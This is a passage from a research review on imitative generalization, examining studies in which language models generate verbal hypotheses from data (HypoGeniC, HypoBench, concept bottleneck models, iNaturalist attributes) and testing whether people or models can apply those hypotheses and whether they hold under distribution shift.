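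Suppose the real rule is that all three numbers are even. The game starts with 12, −36, −36, and the model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. If it tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, it gets a yes both times, which fits the guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would also get a yes, but would refute the guess because the second and third numbers differ.

Across eleven model settings, between 58% and 88% of the tests fitted the current guess. Models that tested against their guesses more often also solved more games. This held even when the researchers gave the models a list of possible rules and said all were equally likely, which makes it less likely that the successful models simply had better expectations.

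GPT-4o solved nine of the 80 games, and in all nine its first guess, made before any testing, was right. (A game counts as solved if any guess was right, even one that the model later dropped.) In the other 71, testing never led it to the rule, so its successes came entirely from its prior. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was right on its first guess in only seven games but eventually solved 58. So newer models can learn a great deal from evidence, at least when the rules are short.

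Reasoning didn't always make the tests better, though. Qwen3-32B solved 41% of the games with reasoning and 33% without it, but the share of its tests that fitted its guess also rose, from 67% to 88%. Telling reasoning models to try the opposite of some feature of the last example, or to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that qualify and one for those that don't, helped more. The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B on games it had played under the first instruction. It then solved 64% of the games without the instruction, and improved from 57% to 77% on a different task, finding out which objects switch on a machine.

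People have the same tendency. In the psychologist Peter Wason's original 1960 study, six of 29 participants named the rule at their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. Those six made an average of 1.79 tests against their idea for each test in its favor, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. The success rates aren't comparable with the models', because Wason used a single rule and let people announce a guess whenever they liked. A test that fits the guess can also refute it if the true rule is narrower. For example, someone who guesses "all odd" and tests 9, 15, 21 will learn that the guess is wrong if the rule is "all prime".

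Imitative generalization is less exposed to this bias than the game. Its score covers every example in D, including those the proposer would never have chosen to look at. The bias matters more if developers let a model pick which examples to study before it proposes a hypothesis.

### Tasks that the model can't already know

The clearest test of whether a model follows the data or its own expectations is a rule that appears nowhere in its training data. GPT-4 found rules for the made-up commands of Qiu and colleagues, which shows that models can follow the data when their expectations don't help. Other results are worse. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025), GPT-4o with iterative refinement scored 96.7 out of 100 on an artificial dataset about shoes, but 50.0 on one modelled on the block game Zendo. *CrossTrace* (2026) reports that the best model on HypoBench,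 a 2025 collection of 194 datasets, discovered 38.8% of the hypotheses, though that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents a harder test, OpenHypBench, which generates data from causal mechanisms that the evaluators know but don't reveal to the model. In some of the datasets, the overall trend reverses within each subgroup, and in others an effect exists only for part of the population. Such a design could include mechanisms that contradict common sense, which would make it possible to detect a model that relied on its expectations.

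Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, used real data instead. They chose two benchmarks that list the measured performance of every design in a large set of neural networks, so they could check any claim about those designs exactly. A typical claim is that one change to a network helps more when another part has a particular setting. A panel of other language models first rated how likely every possible claim was to be true, without seeing any results. A claim the panel thought 30% likely scores 0.7 points if true and −0.3 if false, so a high total means that the claims hold more often than the panel expected.

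Expectations alone took the models surprisingly far. On one benchmark 11% of all possible claims are true, but 79% of those that Claude Sonnet made without any measurements were. The subject is obscure, but models evidently know enough about neural networks in general to do well on it. (Both benchmarks were also several years old, so their training data may have included discussions of them.)

To see whether measurements added anything, Yang and Shi let a GPT model choose 100 small experiments and read the results before making its claims. In two controls, they shuffled the results among the experiments or withheld them. On both benchmarks, the model scored higher with the real results than in either control, which is direct evidence that its claims depended on the data. But the measurements weren't an efficient way to improve. On one benchmark, asking for 40 claims in a single call did as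 well, and on the other, the share of true claims fell from 69% to 50% as the model turned to claims that the panel had thought unlikely. An apparent benefit for Claude models disappeared when the researchers corrected a bias in their scoring.

In the same study, the researchers had Claude Opus rate claims for novelty and quality, and used those ratings, rather than the facts, to optimize the instructions and steps by which other models produced their claims. The ratings went up for all three generating models on both benchmarks, while the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The researchers tried only one such procedure, and novelty and quality aren't the same as plausibility. In imitative generalization, the fit to D would also count against false claims. But if a language model replaces people in estimating Prior(z), the search will also optimize for that model's opinions, and will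 tend to find texts that the model overrates.

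## Can people label new cases with a description written by a model?

In imitative generalization, people rate how plausible a text is, and they also label unfamiliar cases on the assumption that the text is true. Most systems use a model or a program for the labeling, but a few researchers have used people. In the earliest of these experiments, people also wrote the texts.

### Instructions from one person to another

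In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021), Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues turned 400 ARC puzzles into a two-player game. The describer sees a puzzle's examples and writes instructions in three parts: what to expect in the input grid, how large the output grid should be, and how to make it. The builder sees only these instructions and a new input, and has to draw the right output. Describers also had to solve the puzzle themselves, and the researchers threw out the instructions of those who failed.

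The game had 323 participants. For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one description enabled another person to draw the right grid. On average, builders succeeded only about half the time, though this isn't a plain average over puzzles because an algorithm chose which puzzles and descriptions each participant got. The 88% is the better guide to whether a usable text exists, because it reflects the best description of each puzzle, and the search for z also keeps the best of many texts. But the lower figure shows that instructions can fail even when their author understood the rule.

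The successful instructions contained much more than the rule. Acquaviva and colleagues sorted 532 phrases from them by function. Comments on which ideas matter were about as common as steps to carry out, and so were checks that readers could use to test their understanding. Describers also restated steps in other words. Additions like these might improve a z too. A restatement makes no new claim, so it should reduce the z's plausibility only slightly, and it may keep readers from making mistakes.

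Computer programs could hardly use these instructions at the time. The researchers built a system that translates descriptions into a small programming language, and tested it on 183 puzzles that people had solved from the words alone. The system solved one puzzle from the same words, and 22 when it could also check its programs against each puzzle's examples. If a system like this had replaced people during the search for z, it would have rejected nearly every good text.

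### Hypotheses from a model

In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave people hypotheses written by a model. Their system adds summaries of published research to HypoGeniC, which learns from its hypotheses' mistakes. They recruited 60 people online for two tasks: distinguishing genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and stories written by people from stories written by a language model. Each participant judged 14 items and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. A control group received no hypotheses, and the other participants received three.

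With the hypotheses, participants' accuracy rose from 57.1% to 64.6% on the reviews and from 58.9% to 73.1% on the stories. Both gains were statistically significant, though the one for reviews only narrowly (p = 0.04). For the stories, participants most often used the hypothesis that human writing is more conversational, while AI writing is more formal and lacks idioms. They reported using at least one hypothesis for more than 90% of the items.

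People are poor at spotting deception without help, so their accuracy had plenty of room to improve. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites an experiment with interview transcripts in which untrained judges were right 54.7% of the time, experts 59.4%, and a machine-learning classifier 77.3%. If hotel reviews are similar, people with three hypotheses would still do much worse than a classifier, and a gap like that could make imitative generalization uncompetitive.

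The researchers chose the three hypotheses by removing each one from a larger set and measuring how much a model's accuracy fell. The human gains are therefore some evidence that testing hypotheses on a model can identify ones that help people. But the control group saw no hypotheses, so part of the gain could come from having any sensible checklist, which might make people read more carefully.

The gain also doesn't show that the hypotheses carried knowledge from the data. For the reviews, the hypothesis people used most was that genuine reviews mention both good and bad points, which they used on half of the items. In the experiments of Liu, Yu and He, GPT-4o had written almost the same hypothesis without seeing any reviews. A third group, given hypotheses from a model that hadn't seen the data, would have shown how much the data contributed.

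Liu, Zhou and colleagues also asked 30 people with graduate degrees in social science to rate the plausibility of hypotheses about the reviews, on a scale from 1 to 5. Hypotheses from the researchers' own system averaged 4.21, and GPT-4o-mini labelled reviews with 77.8% accuracy when it used them. Hypotheses from two commercial tools, NotebookLM and HyperWrite, were rated lower. NotebookLM's averaged 3.65 and gave 53.0% accuracy, while HyperWrite's averaged 3.32 and gave 61.6%. So the raters rated the most accurate set most plausible, but they rated NotebookLM's hypotheses above HyperWrite's, which were more accurate.

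### Advice about unfamiliar games

Hotel reviews are familiar, so readers may have had their own ideas about which ones were fake. A stricter test is to give people a text about something they can't know in advance, such as GPT-6 Astra's notes on unfamiliar games. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, ran a test like this with a different system.

The researchers used ten small video games in which everything is a colored square. Players have to find out which squares are deadly and how to win. The researchers' system keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, each written as a program, and updates them as it plays. A language model, Llama 3.1, then turns the most likely set into advice for the next player.

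The experiment had 120 participants in three equal groups. One group learned only by playing, the second also had advice from an earlier human player, and the third had advice from the system. The researchers scored performance from 0 to 1 according to how many levels people completed and how quickly. Human advice raised the score by 0.12 and the system's advice raised it by 0.15, but the difference between these gains could easily be due to chance. Human advice also reduced the typical number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25.

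The gain is good evidence that people can use what a machine has learned and put into words, because nobody could have guessed the rules of these games. Advice helped least in games that depend on fast reactions and precise movement. Those skills, like recognising dog breeds, are hard to learn from a description.

A player can also test advice, whereas someone labelling D* never finds out whether a label was right. About 11% of the human messages contained errors. One player who was wrongly told that green blocks were dangerous avoided them for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times over the same period. That player may eventually hit a green block by accident and learn that it is harmless, but a labeller with a bad text would keep making the same mistake.

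The system itself learned more from machine-written advice than from human advice. This held even when the machine-written advice came from watching people play, so the human players' knowledge wasn't the problem. People wrote analogies, such as comparing an orange square to the Terminator, and general tips, such as taking time to look for safe patterns. The system couldn't use these, though human readers could easily. A text that works well for people might therefore score low when a model applies it.

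### How closely do models agree with people?

Zhong and colleagues checked whether the model that stands in for crowdworkers in their 2023 system ranked the 13 confirmed findings as the crowdworkers did. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, this would mean that the model and the crowdworkers put a random pair of hypotheses in the same order about three times in four.

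The comparison covers only thirteen findings, and picking promising ones probably made their scores more alike than those of hypotheses in general, which tends to lower a correlation. But the comparison averages over many texts, so it doesn't show how often the model and people disagree about a single text.

A second experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows that optimizing for a model's judgment can raise the scores a model gives much more than the scores people give. They had a language model write and score several descriptions of small groups of texts, then trained it on the best. After training, the average validity of its descriptions rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by its own scoring, but only from 0.07 to 0.10, about a fifth as much, by the crowdworkers' judgments. Barnes's procedure guards against this by having people judge new kinds of text during the search.

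Even two models can differ greatly in how well they use the same text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave one model hypotheses that another had written and used. Accuracy changed by less than five points in 11 of 20 comparisons and fell by more in the other nine, once by 24 points. The second model may have misread the hypotheses or known less about the task, or the text may have helped the first model for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

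GPT-4 couldn't follow some of its own rules, and when a model can't follow a text, the text looks worse than it is. A different problem arises when the model does better than people could.

### When the executor already knows the answer

Imitative generalization relies on people's general knowledge, so a model standing in for them is allowed to use whatever they would know without the text. But if the model knows more than they do, its results will overestimate how well they would label cases with a given text, and good and bad texts will look alike.

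In the extreme case, every text fits D equally well, so the search picks the one people find most plausible. This can happen even if the model was never given the labels in D, because it may have learned the answers from its original training data.

In an invented example, a model sorts 100 photographs, half of huskies and half of malamutes. One guide correctly describes malamutes as heavier, with brown eyes, and huskies as lighter, often with blue eyes. A second guide swaps the two descriptions. The researchers also repeat the test with made-up names in place of "husky" and "malamute", so that the model can't use prior information about the breeds.

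| Text | Correct with real names | Correct with made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 50 |
| Correct guide | 94 | 80 |
| Swapped guide | 90 | 20 |

With real names, the model labels 92 photographs correctly without a guide, 94 with the correct guide and 90 with the swapped one. Compared with having no guide, the correct guide therefore adds 2 correct labels and the swapped one removes 2. Compared with guessing, which would get 50 right, the guides would seem to add 44 and 40. The correct guide would add many more than 2 for someone who didn't know the breeds. With made-up names, the correct guide adds 30 correct labels and the swapped one removes 30.

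### Controls with real data

Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with no hypotheses, with hypotheses it wrote from only a description of the task, and with hypotheses HypoGeniC generated from labelled data. The test cases came from different sources than the labelled data.

| Task | No hypotheses | Written without data | Written from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | 55.5% | 68.7% | 75.2% |
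| Human or AI-written stories, first version | 50.0% | 49.0% | 81.7% |
| Human or AI-written stories, second version | 56.3% | 53.0% | 68.6% |
| The more persuasive of two texts | 81.2% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| Signs of stress in Reddit posts | 64.6% | 65.0% | 76.6% |

On persuasion, GPT-4o-mini was 82.2% accurate with the hypotheses from data and nearly as accurate without any hypotheses, so they added little. On the reviews, the hypotheses from data added almost 20 points, but hypotheses written without data added two thirds as much. On the first version of the stories, GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance without hypotheses or with its own untested ideas, but was right more than 80% of the time with hypotheses from data. Those hypotheses must have contained something that the model didn't already know how to use.

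Another possible control is an irrelevant text, or one from a different task. This keeps the prompt about as long and still gives the model a pattern to apply, but a bad text can also mislead the model. NotebookLM's hypotheses, some of which Liu, Zhou and colleagues found invalid or irrelevant, lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on persuasion to 69.0%. Accuracy with the hypotheses from data was 13 points higher than with NotebookLM's, but only one point higher than with no hypotheses. An experimenter who compared them only with the bad text would greatly overestimate how much they help.

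Hiding what the labels mean directly limits the information the executor can use. When Liu, Yu and He did this, the accuracy of the best hypotheses fell by about two points on average, and by four or five for hotel reviews. So the label meanings helped a little, but on average the executor was nearly as accurate with the pattern alone. Hiding the names doesn't remove the model's other background knowledge, though. If the pattern is that a comment contains insults, the executor can find such comments whether or not it is told that the label means "unhealthy".

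When the rules are made up, no executor can already know the answer. ARC puzzles and the video games of Colas and colleagues both have this advantage. But made-up tasks also keep people from using much of the background knowledge that imitative generalization relies on. Labeling real but unfamiliar dog breeds would be a compromise, since people could still use what they know about dogs.

The executor's knowledge also matters less if a hypothesis is about something a program can count. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents a system that writes some hypotheses of this kind, such as that genuine hotel reviews contain more exact prices and room numbers than fake ones. A person or program can count these details without judging which reviews are genuine. But a hypothesis that can be checked by counting may still be a shortcut. The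 system also found that phrases such as "alternative facts" are more common in human-written stories than in AI-written ones, which may be true of its dataset but would help little in recognising a fairy tale written by a person.

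## Do verbal hypotheses still hold when the data change?

A hypothesis about phrases like "alternative facts" might fail on the next collection of stories, and only a test in which D* differs from D would show this. A few researchers have run such tests.

### A bank of hypotheses

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, tested this on HypoGeniC, a system that keeps a bank of up to 20 hypotheses. A language model writes the first hypotheses from ten labelled examples. The system then goes through the training examples one at a time, and the model makes a separate prediction with each of the ten top-ranked hypotheses. If too many of these predictions are wrong, the system adds the example to a list of failures. Once the list holds ten examples, the model reads them and writes five new hypotheses. The system ranks these with the old ones and keeps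 the highest-ranked in the bank.

The ranking depends on a reward:

reward = accuracy so far + 0.5 × √(log t / n)

Here n is the number of examples on which the system has tried the hypothesis, and t is the number of training examples it has processed. The second term is a bonus for hypotheses with few trials. When t is 100, a hypothesis that was right on 70% of 80 examples gets 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82, and one that was right on 60% of 20 examples gets 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84. The less accurate one ranks higher, so the system keeps testing it. As trials accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the ranking depends mostly on accuracy. The reward has no term for how plausible a hypothesis is.

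Zhou and colleagues tried HypoGeniC on four tasks with three language models, Claude-2.1, Mixtral and GPT-3.5-turbo. They compared it with few-shot prompting, which puts three labelled examples in the prompt, and with fine-tuning, which adjusts a network's weights to fit the labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B. The table gives each method's best score on new cases from the same source.

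| Task | Few-shot prompting | HypoGeniC | Fine-tuned on 200 examples | Fine-tuned on 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of shoes a customer will buy (invented rule) | 79.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | 56.3% | 75.3% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| Headline that got more clicks | 60.0% | 63.7% | 49.7% | 60.0% |
| Tweet that got more retweets | 62.0% | 62.7% | 50.7% | 62.0% |

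HypoGeniC had at most 200 examples. Its lead over few-shot prompting on headlines and tweets is too small to mean much, because each of those scores has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. HypoGeniC's scores are also the best from among all the settings the researchers tried. On hotel reviews, fine-tuning did much better. Zhou and colleagues suspect that single words are very informative there, and that a fine-tuned network picks up on them more easily than a language model does.

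### From Chicago to four cities

Single words may also stop working when the data change. The original reviews all describe 20 hotels in Chicago, and the word "Chicago" is one sign of a fake. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) uses language models to turn such words into general statements about how fake reviews differ from genuine ones. Adding the statements to the prompt helped all four models tested on Chicago reviews. General statements might also work better than single words on new data. If people who invent a review tend to name the city, "fake reviews name the city" could hold for hotels in Houston, where the word "Chicago" would not help.

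For their own shifted test, Zhou and colleagues used a second collection, with hotel reviews from four cities and different websites. The results for Claude-2.1 and the fine-tuned networks follow.

| Method | Chicago reviews | Four-city reviews | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 200 examples | 84.0% | 73.0% | −11.0 |
| RoBERTa, 1,000 examples | 91.0% | 79.7% | −11.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, 200 examples | 88.7% | 78.7% | −10.0 |
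| Llama-2-7B, 1,000 examples | 92.3% | 88.7% | −3.6 |
| Claude-2.1, no examples or hypotheses | 31.0% | 27.7% | −3.3 |
| Claude-2.1, few-shot prompting | 51.0% | 41.7% | −9.3 |
| Claude-2.1, single best hypothesis | 67.3% | 71.7% | +4.4 |
| Claude-2.1, weighted vote of relevant hypotheses | 68.0% | 74.7% | +6.7 |

The hypotheses remained accurate on the new reviews, while the fine-tuned networks lost accuracy. The single best hypothesis also gained 3.4 points with each of the other two language models. But the hypotheses may not work better on the new reviews, because with a wider range of settings, Claude-2.1 had reached 75.3% on the Chicago reviews, slightly above its best score on the new ones.

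Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B was still more accurate on the new reviews, with 78.7% from the same 200 examples and 88.7% from 1,000. Zhou and colleagues point out that HypoGeniC beat RoBERTa on these reviews by 1.7 points, but this holds only for RoBERTa trained on 200 examples. Someone who has to label D* would care about accuracy on D*, not how far it fell, so on this test they would have done better to fine-tune Llama-2-7B and ignore the hypotheses. The competitiveness problem Barnes worried about therefore persists here even under a distribution shift.

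Zhou and colleagues also tried two other ways of using the same hypotheses. In one, the prompt lists the hypotheses along with Chicago reviews that each had classified correctly, and the model picks a hypothesis and labels the new review in a single step. In the other, the model picks a hypothesis in the same way, then labels the review in a fresh prompt with only that hypothesis and the new review. On the four-city reviews, the single-step version lost 1.7, 8.3 and 4.0 points with the three models, while the two-step version gained 3.0, 3.4 and 4.3. The researchers attribute this to the model drawing on the Chicago reviews whenever they are in the prompt, even when told to use only the hypothesis. The result is good evidence for having whoever labels D* work from the text without seeing the examples behind it, as imitative generalization does.

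Without hypotheses, Claude-2.1 scored 31% on the Chicago reviews, far below chance for a task with two equally common answers. If its errors were wrong answers and not refusals, reversing all its answers would have given 69.0% on the Chicago reviews and 72.3% on the others, about what the best hypothesis achieved. Claude-2.1 may therefore have already been able to tell the two kinds of review apart, and needed a hypothesis only to learn which kind was fake. The other two models scored close to 50% without hypotheses, so this can't explain their gains, which were smaller.

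*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* compares a later system with HypoGeniC and another method on test sets from the original source and on sets that differ in source, period or subject. The later system had the highest accuracy in nine of ten comparisons. The paper suggests that repeated refinement filters out spurious correlations. But the system also had the highest accuracy on most of the test sets from the original source, where a spurious correlation would not lower accuracy, so its hypotheses may simply be better in general.

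### Written questions about birds

HypoGeniC's hypotheses are single sentences that a language model applies as it sees fit. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, leave less to the executor. Their classifier is a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" A language model answers each question for each case, and a simple formula turns the answers into a prediction:

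P(y = 1 | x) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁c₁(x) + … + θ_K c_K(x))

Each c is 1 for yes and 0 for no, each θ is a weight fitted to the data, and σ converts the total into a probability. The case can influence the prediction only through the answers, so researchers call this design a concept bottleneck.

The system improves the list by replacing one question at a time. It splits D at random into two parts. It extracts short phrases from the first part, choosing those that predict what the other questions don't, and a language model reads these phrases and proposes new questions. The system uses the second part to decide whether to accept a new question. If the labels in that part are at least as probable with the new question as with the old one, the system accepts it. If they are only a tenth as probable, it accepts the new question 10% of the time.

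The language model's prior affects the result through the questions the model proposes. By Bayes' rule, a question's weight should be its prior times its fit to the first part of the data times its fit to the second. If the model proposes questions in proportion to the first two factors, only the third has to be calculated, so nobody has to assign the prior a number. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that real language models meet this condition only roughly, but they prove that the system still converges on the most predictive questions as D grows, even when the model's prior is poor.

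That proof doesn't show that the chosen question will still predict well after a distribution shift, because "most predictive" means most predictive on data like D. If "Is the ground white?" predicts the labels in D slightly better than any question about the dog, the system will converge on the question about the ground.

Feng and colleagues tested the system on telling apart the species within each of 37 bird families. They replaced the species names with codes and asked the language model only for concepts that predict "Y". On photographs from the same collection, the system was right 68.0% of the time. A concept model built on 312 features that people had chosen and annotated scored 65.8%, and an ordinary image network, ResNet, scored 66.4%. The margins of error are wide enough that the three may be equally good.

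The shifted test used birds of a species that the classifier had never seen. It had no right answer to give, so the researchers measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is zero when a classifier puts all its probability on one species and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The new system averaged 0.865, compared with 0.626 to 0.842 for the other concept models and 0.914 for ResNet, the ordinary network. So the paper's claim of greater robustness holds against the other concept models but not against ResNet, and the margins of error again overlap.

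A husky on grass is a different kind of test because it has a right answer, but knowing when to be unsure would still help. The system averages the predictions from several lists of questions. If some lists had questions about the dog and others had questions about the snow, their predictions for a husky on grass would differ, and the average would be uncertain rather than confidently wrong. Written questions can also reveal an unusual case directly. When Feng and colleagues gave the bunting classifier a photograph of a dog wearing rainbow wings, the language model output a probability of 0.5 for the question about vibrant feathers, with the explanation that the colors were vibrant but the wings had no feathers.

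### Plants with hidden names

Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick (2024) came closer to the husky problem in *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models*, though mostly by accident. Their system learns a list of written attributes for each class without being given the class's name. The executor is CLIP, the model that ranked VisDiff's proposals. It compares a photograph with every attribute of each class, and the system picks the class with the highest average score.

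The search starts from random attributes. For each class, the system gives the language model Llama 2 up to ten earlier attribute lists, ranked by how well they worked, and Llama 2 writes another. The system keeps new lists that classify the training images better. Llama 2 isn't given the images or the class names, so it can't recall a description from a field guide and can only find patterns in how well different words have worked.

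The researchers used five families from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with five or six species in each. They also used two sets of invented objects, which an image generator had drawn from meaningless words. The table compares the results from the learned attributes with the best result from methods that had the class names.

| Images | Best method with class names | Learned attributes |
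|---|---|---|
| Lichen | 30.0% | 48.3% |
| Wrasse (fish) | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| Wild rye (grass) | 36.0% | 58.0% |
| Manzanita (shrub) | 28.0% | 58.0% |
| Bulrush (herb) | 26.0% | 42.0% |
| Invented objects, first set | 38.7% | 79.2% |
| Invented objects, second set | 38.8% | 59.4% |

The scores are spaced in steps that suggest only 50 or 60 test photographs per family, so individual scores are imprecise, but the learned attributes scored higher every time. The attributes evidently contained information from the images. Neither the language model nor CLIP could have known the classes of invented objects beforehand.

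Squirreltail, a wild rye, is the only species in its group that commonly grows in dry places. The attributes the system learned for it were names of desert plants. As in the example of the husky on snow, the system relied on the habitat, but here the shortcut appeared in a real search and was expressed in words. Chiquier and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, because a person can read the list and notice the bias, which nobody could do with an ordinary network's weights.

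The paper's main text reports no test with a changed background. Tests on photographs of squirreltail in a garden, or of another wild rye among cacti, would show how much of the 58% depended on the desert background. The list is also hard to audit, because a reader has to know that the plants it names grow in deserts and that the other wild ryes mostly don't. Someone who doesn't know this might accept the list as a description of what squirreltail looks like.

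### Three reasons a written rule might carry over

A written hypothesis might do better on D* than a network trained on D for several reasons. People's sense of plausibility may have kept shortcuts out of the text, as Christiano and Barnes hope. The text may also be too short to include many quirks of D, or the executor may already have been able to do the task.

People's sense of plausibility had at most an indirect influence on these results. HypoGeniC and the systems of Feng and Chiquier all choose texts by how well they fit the data, and none asks people to rate candidates during the search. Any human expectations the language model had absorbed didn't keep the desert plants out. Feng and colleagues did ask four clinicians, but only after the search, to rate questions that their system had learned for predicting which heart-failure patients would return to the hospital. The questions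 averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 3 for how predictive they seemed, and those from other methods averaged 2.1 or less.

Brevity does protect against some errors. If 200 examples are labelled by coin flips, a large network can memorise all 200 labels. If a system instead tries 100 hypotheses that are no better than coin flips, the best of them will be right on about 59% of the examples by luck. The hypotheses fit chance patterns less closely than the network does, so their accuracy has less room to fall on new data.

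This protection disappears if the text can grow. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model wrote text-matching patterns to find personal information in court decisions. When the model revised its patterns to fix failures, their score on dates, quantities and case numbers fell from 74.2 to 63.2 out of 100, because the revisions fitted the particular failures it had seen. Accepting a revision only if it also worked on held-back documents raised the score to 83.5. Testing on held-back documents can expose a pattern that only lists names from the training set, but not a shortcut that also works on the held-back documents.

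Nor does brevity keep out a shortcut that is easy to name, and a desert plant's name takes only a word or two.

The executor's own knowledge could well explain some of the gain on the hotel reviews. On the Chicago set, hypotheses written by GPT-3.5-turbo were right 57.3% of the time when GPT-3.5-turbo applied them and 75.3% when Claude-2.1 did. Claude-2.1's accuracy varied less, from 67.3% to 75.3%, depending on which model wrote the hypotheses. Some of the gain may also come from extra reasoning, because the prompts with a hypothesis included an instruction to think step by step, while those without one asked for an immediate answer.

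The proposer may already have known the task too. Liu, Yu and He found that HypoGeniC's hypotheses were about as accurate when the model had seen no examples. If a hypothesis didn't come from the Chicago reviews, we shouldn't expect it to get worse in another city, so its stability isn't evidence that anyone learned the right lesson from D. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a framework for using these models in economics, argues that to judge whether a model's hypotheses will be good in new settings, researchers have to rule out that its training data already covered the settings they test. Zhou and colleagues reply that their models can't have memorised the answers because they did poorly without hypotheses. That is a fair argument about the individual reviews, but several of the hypotheses match published findings, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives, and a model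 could have read those findings without memorising any reviews.

The best evidence against this explanation is Liu, Zhou and colleagues' test on AI-written stories, where hypotheses learned from data helped GPT-4o-mini far more than hypotheses written without data. The experiment can't show whether the learned hypotheses still worked on stories from new sources because they were plausible or because they were short.

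### Comparisons that would separate them

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one thing and measure accuracy on D*.

| Comparison on D* | What a difference would point to | Nearest existing result |
|---|---|---|
| Same executor with the text, with no text, and with a wrong text | How much the text adds to the executor's knowledge | The story test, without the wrong text |
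| Same hypotheses, with and without training examples in view | Whether details of D do harm when they reach the executor | The single-step and two-step versions of HypoGeniC |
| Short and long texts from the same search, with equal fit to D | Whether brevity helps | *RuleChef*'s revisions, on unshifted data |
| Plausible and implausible texts of equal length, with equal fit to D | Whether plausibility helps | None of these experiments |

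The last comparison tests the human prior, and it needs a dataset with a known shortcut. Researchers could start from squirreltail and collect photographs in which habitat correlates with species. A system like that of Chiquier and colleagues would write many attribute lists, and the researchers would pick pairs of lists that have the same length and classify D equally well. People who had never seen the test photographs would judge which list in each pair more plausibly described a grass. The researchers would then test both lists on photographs with the habitats swapped. If the preferred lists did no better, any accuracy that carried over would have to be due to brevity or the executor's knowledge.

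Researchers would need to run the comparison with both botanists and people who know little about plants. If the botanists' choices did better on the swapped photographs but the other group's did not, a human prior would work for squirreltail but would be unlikely to help with subjects that have no experts yet.

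## How much of what a trained network learns can be put into words?

A list of attributes that botanists find plausible could still be less accurate than an ordinary network, because it might omit most of what the network learned. In his 2022 comment, Christiano suggested a way to measure this gap. A service for training classifiers would also give developers a written hypothesis and the percentage of the classifier's performance it explains, based on how people would label the data if they relied on the hypothesis. He expected this to expose many bugs and spurious correlations.

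He guessed that the percentage might be very close to 100% for systems that are mostly weaker than people. If so, developers could often replace the classifier with predicted human judgments, for example where mistakes on new data would be serious.

Barnes doubts that text can convey everything a network has learned, especially about subjects like protein folding. This doesn't contradict Christiano's guess, because networks predict protein shapes far better than people can. But imitative generalization is meant for systems that far outperform people.

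### Making the percentage exact

One way to define the percentage is by accuracy:

share explained = (accuracy with the text − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance)

Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, the classifier 90%, and people using the text 78%. The classifier is 40 points better than guessing and people using the text are 28 points better, so the text explains 28/40, or 70%, of the classifier's improvement over guessing.

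Some of that 70% may come from what people already knew. If they would have been right 70% of the time without the text, then the text closed 8 points of the 20-point gap between them and the classifier, or 40%. The 40% better measures how much the text taught them, while the original 70% is more useful for judging whether people could replace the classifier.

Neither figure measures how often people and the classifier give the same label. With two labels and these accuracies, they could agree on as many as 88% of the cases or as few as 68%. If every husky in D is on snow, people given a text about wolf-like dogs might label every photograph the same way as a network that counts white pixels. The text would then explain 100% of the network's accuracy while describing a rule the network doesn't use.

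Developers could catch this by measuring agreement between the text and the network on D*, which doesn't require knowing the right labels. Different labels for a husky on grass, for example, would show that the two follow different rules, but not which is right.

### Recovering rules that someone planted

If a text explains 70% of what a network learned, the other 30% may be impossible to put into words, or a better search might have found the words. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by choosing a rule, generating data from it, and checking whether a system recovers the rule.

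In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted rules in five invented tasks. In one, a college admits applicants with an A in mathematics and at least one publication. In another, posts by voters express the relevant opinions indirectly, so a system first has to work out which opinions matter. The researchers ran HypoGeniC, the system with a bank of hypotheses, using four language models.

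Each system's score was the share of relevant features it found, multiplied by a rating from 0 to 1 of how correctly it described their effects. A system that found four features out of five, with an average rating of 0.75, would score 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. GPT-4o did the rating, and on 100 sampled pairs of hypotheses it agreed with people 89% of the time about whether the features matched.

| Planted rule | Recovery |
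|---|---|
| One feature, clean data | 93.8% (DeepSeek), 75.0% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Two levels of interacting features | 100% (Llama), 93.8% (Qwen) |
| Deeper interactions | 38.8% (DeepSeek, the best of the four) |
| Some labels wrong | 40.0% (DeepSeek), 36.2% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Irrelevant features added | 41.7% (GPT-4o-mini), 38.3% (DeepSeek) |

(*CrossTrace* credits the 38.8% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the 2026 version of *HypoBench* it belongs to the DeepSeek model.)

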